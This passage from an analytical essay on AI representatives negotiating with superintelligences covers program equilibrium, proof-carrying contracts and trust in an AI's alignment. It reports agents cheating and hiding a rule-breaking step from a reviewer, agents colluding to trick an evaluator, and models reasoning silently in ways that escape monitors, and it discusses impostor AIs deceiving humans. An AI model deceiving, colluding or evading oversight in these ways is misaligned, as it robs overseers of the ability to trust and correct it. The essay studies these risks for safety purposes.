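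This is possible for some goods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and power seeking. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate evaluator also used a benchmark the agents did not know existed. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method did better on all seven, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. People can therefore confirm that a method works on a measurable failure even if they could not have devised it, which weakens Ruthenis's claim that anyone able to check a good would already have built it.

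But somebody had already worked out how to measure those ten failures. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that have no clear criteria of success. A computer can check a proof from an untrustworthy author, but nobody has written down a theorem whose proof would show that a superintelligence is aligned. Judging whether good results on today's tests mean that a much stronger AI is safe is a fuzzy task, and a dishonest seller would design its fake to mislead us there. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had no known plan to deceive anyone, yet monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer.

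The seller's incentive to be honest depends on how reliably humans can detect a fake solution. Suppose they detect a fake with probability *q*, and otherwise pay the seller something it values at *P*. A genuine solution always passes, but the seller loses *C* by providing it, because a properly aligned AI will claim resources for humans. The seller gets *P* − *C* from a genuine solution and an average of (1 − *q*)*P* from a fake, so it does better by being honest only if *qP* is greater than *C*. If humans catch one fake in ten, they must pay more than ten times what the seller loses, which may be more than they own.

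Humans would be safer buying an explanation than a finished AI. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and thinks people could use it to build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. If alignment has a solution that simple, humans could test each idea on small systems and learn why it works, but if the solution is beyond human understanding, they would have to trust the seller.

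### Five attempts

Humans might not need to be reliably good at alignment if they get several tries. Suppose five companies each build a superintelligence, and each AI has a 20% chance of being aligned. If the outcomes are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one is aligned. If the outcomes are fully correlated, all five succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one is aligned is 20%.

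The mistakes of current models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Exam errors are not alignment failures, but companies that use similar training methods could easily share a flaw in those methods, so 67% is probably too high.

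Humans would still have to pick the right AI. If they chose one of the five at random, it would be aligned 20% of the time, whether the chances were independent or correlated. The extra attempts help only if people can tell an aligned candidate from a misaligned one better than chance.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a partial way around this. Its algorithm draws an output from one model at random and computes how likely each model was to produce it. It tends to accept outputs that several models were likely to produce and to reject those that only one was likely to produce.

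Suppose people assume that two of the five AIs are safe. The algorithm compares how likely each AI is to make a given proposal. It accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all five. If one AI would propose a certain treaty half the time and the others would each propose it one time in a thousand, the chance of acceptance is about 1%. After a set number of rejections, the algorithm stops without accepting a proposal. If that limit is ten, the risk of a harmful result is at most ten times the average risk from the two safest AIs, whichever they are.

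But one aligned AI is no longer enough. If each of the five AIs independently has a 20% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least two are aligned is only 26%. If exactly two are aligned, the other three could still block every agreement by assigning zero probability to anything the aligned pair might propose. Preventing this requires an aligned majority, which has a 6% chance if the AIs' chances of being aligned are independent and a 20% chance if they are fully correlated. The method also requires the safe models to make similar proposals, which even harmless models often don't. And its guarantee covers one output at a time, whereas a negotiation consists of many.

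### What the objection leaves standing

Because of this dilemma, choosing a representative cannot replace solving alignment. People who have only misaligned AIs, or who cannot tell which of their AIs is faithful, gain nothing by naming one as their negotiator. Trusted checkers, coalitions and purchases all leave part of the alignment problem unsolved, usually how to tell whether a solution has worked.

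The proposal still makes sense for an AI that is aligned but not dominant. Such an AI must reliably keep to its mandate and accept correction, and be capable enough to deal with its counterparts, but it need not understand everything that humans value. Its principals need good evidence that it meets these requirements before they appoint it. How often an AI would be aligned but not dominant depends on how quickly alignment methods spread between developers, and on whether the first misaligned superintelligences are already running by then.

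## Making a representative's policy readable to other AIs

An aligned AI that is not dominant still has to convince its counterparts that it will keep its side of a deal. It could do this by letting them see how it makes decisions. Game theorists have studied an extreme case, in which every party can read the others' decision procedures in full before anyone acts.

### Programs that cooperate with copies

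In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the source code of the others, and its output is its player's move in the original game. Because a program can make its move depend on what the others would do, a player can submit a conditional promise.

In a program equilibrium of such a game, no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. Take the prisoner's dilemma from before, in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the ordinary game. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium too. Both players submit a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise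 defects. Two copies get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two copies defect against each other if one has an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to draw it up in advance.

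A representative and its counterparts would have different builders and goals, so their code would not match by chance. If they could talk first, they might agree to submit identical programs. Consensus-1, the enforcer that the AIs in *AI 2027* design together, is roughly a program of this kind. But if two parties can't talk or can't agree on a program, each needs one that can tell from unfamiliar code whether the other will cooperate.

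### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs if each program is encoded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

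Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see. Each must find a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it looks as if both searches should fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose the axioms can prove the sentence "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". Löb's theorem says that they can then prove *P* itself. For two FairBots, the argument goes like this:

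1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *P* were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each would then cooperate, so *P* would be true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the two programs' code, so the axioms can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove *P*. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

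That shows that the players cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this separately from the other half of an equilibrium proof, showing that neither player gains by switching programs. The second half is easy here because a player who swaps FairBot for a program that defects will face defection in return and get 1 instead of 2.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and use different axioms, provided the axioms have enough in common. This makes FairBot much more useful than the copy-checker when the parties have separate designers.

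The argument depends on what the program looks for. Two programs that cooperate *unless* they find a proof that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, by the same reasoning with the moves exchanged, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when one of these programs meets FairBot. The generous program cooperates and FairBot defects, so at the payoffs used here the generous program gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. A representative that gave its counterparts the benefit of the doubt could do very badly for its principals.

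FairBot has a weakness from a selfish player's point of view, because it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone when it could safely defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against unconditional cooperators. Within the class of proof-based programs they study, a program can cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator only if it checks how they treat other programs, since both will cooperate with it.

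An AI trained to be kind no matter what others do would therefore make a poor representative. A counterpart that used PrudentBot would read its code, see that it never retaliates, and exploit it.

PrudentBot's second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that the defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof must assume it.

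The results so far allow proofs of any length, which no physical computer can search through. Critch's version of FairBot looks only at proofs shorter than *k* characters. If *k* is tiny, the search finds nothing and both programs defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof lengths, which implies that two such programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. The result also covers programs that differ in code and search limit, provided that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and that each one's search limit grows fast enough with the length of the other's code.

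Limits on length cause more trouble for PrudentBot's kind of test. Duclaux and colleagues show that a program with a budget of *k* characters can't always prove that another search of the same size will fail. How much longer such a proof must be is an open problem. It may therefore be easier to find out that a counterpart will cooperate than to find out that it would refuse somebody else.

Barasz and colleagues say their theorems do not yet imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Their set-up assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even the versions with limited proofs might need impossibly long computations.

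### Cooperation by simulation

A program could skip the proof and run the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a remedy in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response.

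Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* against this program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. In the game used here, each player starts with 1, gains 2 if the other cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below one half, the opponent's expected payoff rises with *q*, so it does best by always cooperating. At ε = 0.1, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. If ε is above one half, the program cooperates so often without checking the opponent's behavior that the opponent does better by defecting.

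When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on until a run cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each earlier run copies that move, so both players cooperate. If each run has a probability ε = 0.1 of cooperating without simulating, the chain has ten runs on average, and more than twenty about 12% of the time.

Unlike FairBot, the program loses a little to a constant defector, earning 0.9 on average instead of 1. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.01 but lengthens the average chain to a hundred runs. The longer chain hardly matters for a five-line program, but it could matter a lot if each run simulated a superintelligence.

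Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The method uses a simulation instead of a previous round, so the players need no shared history.

A representative's designers might not know which method a counterpart would use, but this need not prevent cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program, FairBot, PrudentBot and a fourth program all cooperate with one another. The fourth looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. PrudentBot needs a slight change to tolerate the simulating program, which occasionally cooperates even with a program that always defects. Only the copy-checker is incompatible with the rest.

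### Two AIs and a group of humans

These programs can show what a representative would add. Suppose two AIs and a group of humans play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and each party adds up the payoffs from its two games. Both AIs use PrudentBot. The humans can't read the AIs' code, so, like a program that ignores its input, they can only cooperate with both AIs or defect against both.

| The humans | Each AI gets | The humans get |
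| --- | --- | --- |
| Submit no program and always defect | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Submit no program and always cooperate | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Have a representative that uses FairBot | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The representative doubles what wary humans get. Each AI also gets 1 more than it would from dealing with wary humans, so the AIs have a reason to welcome the representative. But the AIs would do even better with trusting humans who had no representative, so an AI that expected humans to trust it would want to keep them from appointing one.

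Making the representative's policy readable doesn't change how much human cooperation is worth to other AIs. The table uses an assumed value of 2 for each AI. If the value were *x*, an AI would get *x* from mutual cooperation with the humans and 1 from mutual defection, so it would refuse any deal when *x* was below 1, even if it could read the representative's code perfectly and believed the offer.

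The AIs can still shut the humans out. Suppose their dealings with each other are worth twice as much as in the table, so each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Each submits a program that cooperates with the other AI only if that AI defects against the humans. An AI that keeps to this pact gets 5, with 4 from the other AI and 1 from the representative. An AI that breaks it to cooperate with the representative gets 4, with 2 from each. The pact is therefore stable, although both AIs would get 6 if neither insisted on it. They have no good reason to form such a pact in this game, but they would have one if they could divide up what the humans own. Tennenholtz also showed that program equilibrium makes many arrangements possible. A readable representative adds some that are better for humans, but it doesn't remove the worse ones.

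Barasz and colleagues list a related problem as unsolved. Three agents that can read each other's code must divide a prize, and they lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. The agents can learn which promises the others will keep by reading their code, but they still have no way to determine which division to promise.

A more mechanical problem with simulation is that it may never stop when three parties play together. In the table, each pair plays separately, so a simulation involves only two programs. Suppose instead that each party makes one choice that affects both others, and each program simulates both before choosing. At ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 further runs on average, and the chance of ever stopping is one in nine. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* confirms that Oesterheld's method does not generally extend to games with three or more players.

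### From short programs to neural networks

FairBot is only a few lines long, and the people who study it know what each line does. Nobody understands a neural network that well. Critch's theorem requires the proof-search limit to grow somewhat faster than the length of the other side's code, which would already be demanding if that code were a network. A worse problem is that a useful proof of reasonable length may not exist. The statement "this network will honour the treaty" has no obvious translation into arithmetic, and nobody designed the network to make that statement easy to prove.

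Simulating a network is less demanding than interpreting it, since another AI can run the network without understanding it. But the simulation has to match the real situation closely, because a network that can tell the two apart could cooperate in every simulation and defect when the deal is real.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is black-box testing, which shows a program's outputs but not its workings. However many tests the program passes, its owner can still change its behaviour on untested inputs. Tests help only if the program can't distinguish them from the actual game.

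Parties may still learn something useful from a partial view. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), players choose lists of numbers, including the parameters of neural networks, instead of written programs, and each player's behaviour can depend on the other's numbers. Selfish learning leads to cooperation instead of defection when this dependence is strong enough. With the payoffs used here, a player gains 2 for each unit increase in the other's cooperation and loses 1 for each unit increase in its own. A small step toward cooperation therefore benefits the player if it raises the other's cooperation by more than half as much as the player's own. No one has to prove anything about the network, but its behaviour has to respond reliably to a change in its counterpart.

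Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial views with eight short programs. When every program could read its opponent, the stable outcomes ranged from full cooperation to full defection. They then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, and all of them ended in full cooperation. Next they gave each program only probabilities for which opponent it faced, and had it cooperate if the total probability of programs it would cooperate with was high enough. More information generally led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where the programs had very little information. So a counterpart might not need to see everything, though eight known programs are a very small set compared with the possible designs of a superintelligence.

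Duclaux and colleagues did this work because they worry about AIs cooperating with one another. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation represents two AIs colluding against their human overseers. They cite reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If designers made AIs easier for one another to read so that a representative could join their agreements, they could also make it easier for the other AIs to conspire. Humans would benefit most if the other AIs could read the representative well and each other badly, but those AIs have no reason to accept that arrangement.

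A representative might avoid exposing its whole network by writing a short program to act for it. Its counterparts could then check the program without examining the network. The Python programs in recent experiments with language models are small examples of this.

### Language models that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies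 by name. Models did worse on programs that used random choices, which is a drawback for Oesterheld's method.

The best model's accuracy is above the 75% needed to make cooperation worthwhile in the original game, but below the 90% needed if the lone defector's reward rose to 9. Also, no one wrote the 239 programs to mislead a reader. But these were 2025 models, and a superintelligence would presumably read code far better.

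Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. In each round, an agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing its next one, and the new program then played ten turns. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds each time. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception where it helped.

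Every type of agent did best when paired with a cooperative one. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, though they attempted exploitation more often and only they regularly used feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish type always won.

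The agents' programs used the opponent's code mainly in the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies close to tit for tat, which respond to what the opponent has done. This is sensible over ten rounds, but it means the experiment shows less about single, irreversible agreements, such as two superintelligences dividing the universe, where there is no earlier behavior to respond to.

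*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs written by people could read their opponents' code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose rather than code, and a language model reads and applies them. Prose can express a promise that would be very hard to program, such as "treat humans fairly", but its meaning depends on the model that interprets it.

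Current models can help with the proofs as well as the reading. Duclaux and colleagues expressed their theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the resulting 159,000 lines in about two months. The proofs show how each program in their library acts against the others, except for some pairs whose outcome depends on the open problem about failed searches. People can therefore now analyze programs of this size in practice, though perhaps not the networks that write them.

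### Whether the program shown is the one running

The rules of a program game guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that plays. Outside the theory, an AI could show its counterparts FairBot and run a program that always defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) say explicitly in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that their results assume each institution can fully see the other's true operating procedures.

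One technical answer is remote attestation. A chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. A distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with one from software it has already inspected. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the party has evidence that the chip is running that software.

The counterpart still has to trust whoever made the chip, and a superintelligence might be able to extract the key or tamper with the hardware. The check also covers only one machine, so a second copy of the AI running elsewhere could break the agreement while the first kept it. The AI's principals might also replace the program after the check. The treaty chips in *AI 2027* are meant to address some of these problems.

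Even an accurate fingerprint of a program is of little use unless the program controls something. If FairBot runs on a certified chip but another system controls the factories and power stations, FairBot can announce a decision to cooperate but can't carry it out.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that controls an AI's actions without trying to predict them. The parties write a contract in a formal language, stating conditions that must hold at every moment, a goal that completes the contract, and what happens if time runs out. The AI works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds any money or documents that the contract protects. Before each action, the AI must supply a proof that the action will keep all the conditions true, whatever the outside world does within the limits the contract allows for. The Airlock checks the proof and carries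 out the action only if the proof is correct.

The main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency's AI. The AI may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the right consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by a model that both sides chose beforehand. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate fee of 300 euros.

In a worked example, the agency's AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The AI requests a rating and gets a 5. It requests another and gets the same recorded answer, so it books a hotel rated 8 instead. Later it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock blocks that too. When the AI claims its fee before the visa has arrived, it gets nothing. Once the three nights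 are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family again.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any AI inside the Airlock, including a malicious one, because the proof doesn't depend on the AI's intentions. Both sides can use remote attestation to confirm that the right version of the Airlock is running. They must still trust the Airlock's software, the small program that checks proofs, and the descriptions of what each action can do in the world. If a description is false, a harmful action could get through with a valid proof. The rating model is another weak point, because its ratings are treated as true. A much more capable AI might be able to produce hotel photographs and reviews that get any rating it wants.

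The system currently covers one AI under one contract. An agreement among superintelligences would need something like an Airlock around every resource that mattered, and it would have to stop any party from keeping a powerful AI outside an Airlock. An Airlock can easily hold 300 euros, but it is much harder to see how one could hold a share of the galaxy. It might hold the keys to chips, launch sites or power stations, as long as no one could build others in secret.

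If it worked on that scale, it would weaken the argument that humans can't take part in agreements among superintelligences. Humans would not have to find the proofs, and they could inspect the small program that checks them. They could then hold a misaligned AI to a contract without reading its mind or having a representative read it for them. They would still have to write the contract, and as Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, enforcing the clauses cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Humans bargaining with a superintelligence would want an AI of their own to look for gaps in the wording, but that AI could be an adviser with no power to commit them to anything.

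## Whether other AIs could believe that a representative is aligned

Two parties can do business under an enforced contract without knowing each other's ultimate goals. Agreements among superintelligences might depend more on trust. A counterpart could want to know whether an AI that claims to represent humanity will keep the agreement, whether it really serves humans, and whether it will still do both in a hundred years. Evidence about one of these questions can be no help in answering the others.

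Suppose humans control the world's chip factories, and another AI offers its launch sites in exchange for half of them. Both sides hand over their property on the same day, with inspectors watching. The other AI has to believe that it will get the factories, but it doesn't need to know whether humanity's representative is aligned with humans. A readable program or an enforced contract is enough for a single exchange that both sides can check.

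Proof of alignment could even make other AIs trust the representative less. An AI that reliably does what its principals want would break the agreement if they wanted it to, and many humans would willingly cheat a paperclip maximizer. An aligned AI might keep its word because humans value honesty, but other AIs would have to verify its honesty separately from its concern for humans.

Motives matter more when something happens that the treaty doesn't cover. Suppose a treaty reserves a tenth of the galaxies for humans, and a century later some people copy their minds into computers. The treaty doesn't specify whether the copies count as humans. A counterpart that knows the representative serves humans can study humans and make a reasonable guess at what the representative will demand. If the counterpart knows only that the representative obeys the written clauses, it has little basis for a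 guess.

Successors raise a similar problem, because a superintelligence will probably replace itself with better versions. An AI that wants humans to flourish has a good reason to build a successor that wants the same, but much less reason to make that successor keep a promise to a paperclip maximizer. Since goals tend to last longer than promises, the counterpart has to predict what a much stronger AI with the representative's goals would do.

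Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such shifts in power are a likely cause of war between humans and AIs. If one side is quickly gaining power, both sides can expect today's terms to change, so neither can credibly promise to keep them. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with about as much power as humans, because he thinks bargaining models are of little use for conflicts as unequal as humans stepping on anthills. Superintelligences of roughly equal strength would fit his model better than humans and superintelligences would.

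### False claims to represent humans

Some AIs might treat humans better than they treat each other. The members of a partly aligned coalition would care about humans a little, and an AI that took Matolcsi's simulation proposal seriously might spare humans in the hope of a reward. A misaligned AI could therefore pose as humanity's representative to get better terms. Humans might even have appointed it, if it had deceived them.

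An AI's claim to represent humans proves nothing by itself. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why with a model in which one state decides how much territory to take from another. The second state can first announce what it would fight for. If a firm announcement had no downside and led the first state to take less, any state in the second position would make one, whether or not it meant to fight, so the first state would learn nothing from it.

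Fearon's example is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", but Russia did fight. An honest representative could have the same trouble being believed.

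A counterpart would therefore want to test the claim. Suppose it initially thinks a claimant is 30% likely to be genuine, and has a test that 90% of genuine claimants and 20% of false ones pass. Out of 100 claimants, 27 of the 30 genuine ones pass, along with 14 of the 70 false ones. A pass raises the counterpart's estimate to 27/41, or about 66%, and a failure lowers it to 3/59, or about 5%.

If false claimants have learned to pass 90% of the time, 63 of them pass, along with 27 genuine ones. The counterpart's belief that a claimant who passes is genuine therefore stays at 30%. A false claimant could learn to pass by practising on the test, or its developers could teach it by accident if they kept retraining a model that failed until it passed.

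| Belief before the test | Genuine claimants that pass | False claimants that pass | Belief after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 30% | 90% | 2% | 95% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% |

The last row could describe a world in which generous concessions to humans had attracted more impostors. A second test of the same quality would raise belief from 66% to 90%, but only if impostors that passed the first test were no more likely than other impostors to pass the second, and a skilled liar would probably pass both.

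Impostors make humans worse off even when the impostors get nothing. Suppose a counterpart that cares a little about humans values a concession at 10 if humans receive it and at zero if an impostor does. The counterpart will give up as much as 6.6 to make the concession if it is 66% confident that the representative is genuine, but only 3 if it is 30% confident. If the smallest concession humans would accept requires the counterpart to give up 5, a deal is possible at 66% but not at 30%, even though the genuine representative is equally honest in both cases.

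Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if sending it has a downside that would put off a party that didn't mean it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal because it risks war, which a state unwilling to fight has more reason to fear. A representative could agree to take concessions only in forms useful to humans, such as planets with breathable air on which no one may build datacentres. An impostor that wanted computing power would gain little from them. The counterpart could also give the planets directly to humans. But the impostor might later take the planets or manipulate their owners, so the arrangement would still need some protection after the handover.

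*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI negotiators built on language models could make commitments based on their values instead of revealing their source code. Such commitments would help with cases like the copied minds, because values apply to many situations that a contract leaves out. But the paper lists how to stop agents from falsely claiming principled commitments as an open question. An AI's ability to describe human values well is also no evidence that it holds them, since an AI without those values could learn to describe them from the same texts.

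### Reading a model's goals from the inside

An impostor might find it harder to fake its internal workings than its answers. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean. If a counterpart could find the representative's goals in its activations, it would not have to rely on what the representative says about them.

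Nobody can reliably show that one of today's models is aligned. A complete account of how a model works is probably the closest thing to the proof another AI would want, but two leading interpretability teams have turned to more immediate goals. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into meaningful parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, including catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

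A more modest approach is to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to turn their own internal activity into readable text, and reports that such techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. A translation might show that a model is currently thinking about deceiving someone. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it controlled a galaxy, because the model might not have thought about that yet.

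Researchers need such tools partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

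One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested could manage only six-minute problems. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but the trend makes the recovery in *AI 2027* harder to achieve, since that recovery began with a model whose reasoning people could read.

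The closest existing practice to a counterpart inspecting a representative is an alignment audit, in which people examine a model for worrying tendencies before release. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat audits as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. Finding no worrying tendencies doesn't prove that a model has good intentions, because no audit can rule out an aim that the model neither acts on nor thinks about during the audit.

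These limits apply to human researchers working on 2026 models, so they are only weak evidence about superintelligences. A counterpart might easily read a representative's goals, especially if designers had built the representative to be readable. But the counterpart would need access to the representative's network, which could expose much more than its goals.

### A counterpart that knows more than the principals

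The humans might then understand their representative less than any other party. A counterpart AI could examine the representative, decide whether it was faithful to them, and sign or refuse a treaty on that basis, while the humans still had only test results and the representative's own explanations. They might naturally ask the counterpart what it had found.

Another AI's willingness to sign an agreement is weak evidence to humans that their representative is aligned. The other AI signs when it expects the representative to keep the agreement, and a misaligned representative can do that too. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI makes a deal with an aligned American AI, and in the other it makes one with a misaligned American AI. If other AIs are as willing to sign with misaligned representatives as with aligned ones, their signatures give humans no evidence about which kind they have.

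The counterpart's word about whether a representative is aligned has the same weakness as Russia's warning. An impostor could promise the counterpart a share of what the humans own in return for a good report, much as the designer bribes the checker in Yudkowsky's nanosystem story. A counterpart facing a faithful representative might prefer that humans distrust the representative and shut it down. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 casts doubt on Elara-3, which is aligned.

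A counterpart could still help by giving the humans something they can check themselves, such as a question that their representative answers falsely, which they could put to a copy of the representative. Accusations are easier to support this way than reassurances, because one lie is enough to show that an AI sometimes lies, but even many honest answers don't show that it never does. So humans could reasonably listen to a counterpart's accusations and ignore its praise. Even then, a clever accuser might construct a strange situation in which an honest AI makes a mistake, and the humans would have to decide whether the mistake mattered.

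### What a proof gives away

A representative that lets a counterpart inspect it may also reveal where its servers are, what weapons it has, and the worst terms its principals would accept. Suppose the principals would settle for 10% of the reachable galaxies, and the counterpart would give up 40% to avoid a conflict. If the counterpart reads that minimum in the representative's mandate before making an offer, it will offer 10%.

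Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own largely untested army. Showing Russia this evidence might have persuaded it to compromise, but would also have helped it prepare for the attack.

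In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study a way to solve this problem. In their example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of some territory, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors check, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could then attack by surprise.

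An example shows why Country 2 might refuse. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 would win a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak, so war is worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that Country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.6, Country 2 accepts either way and Country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak Country 2 accepts, leaving Country 1 with 0.8, but a strong one fights, leaving Country 1 with an expected 0.2. The low offer is worth 0.62 on average, so Country 1 makes it and accepts the risk of war.

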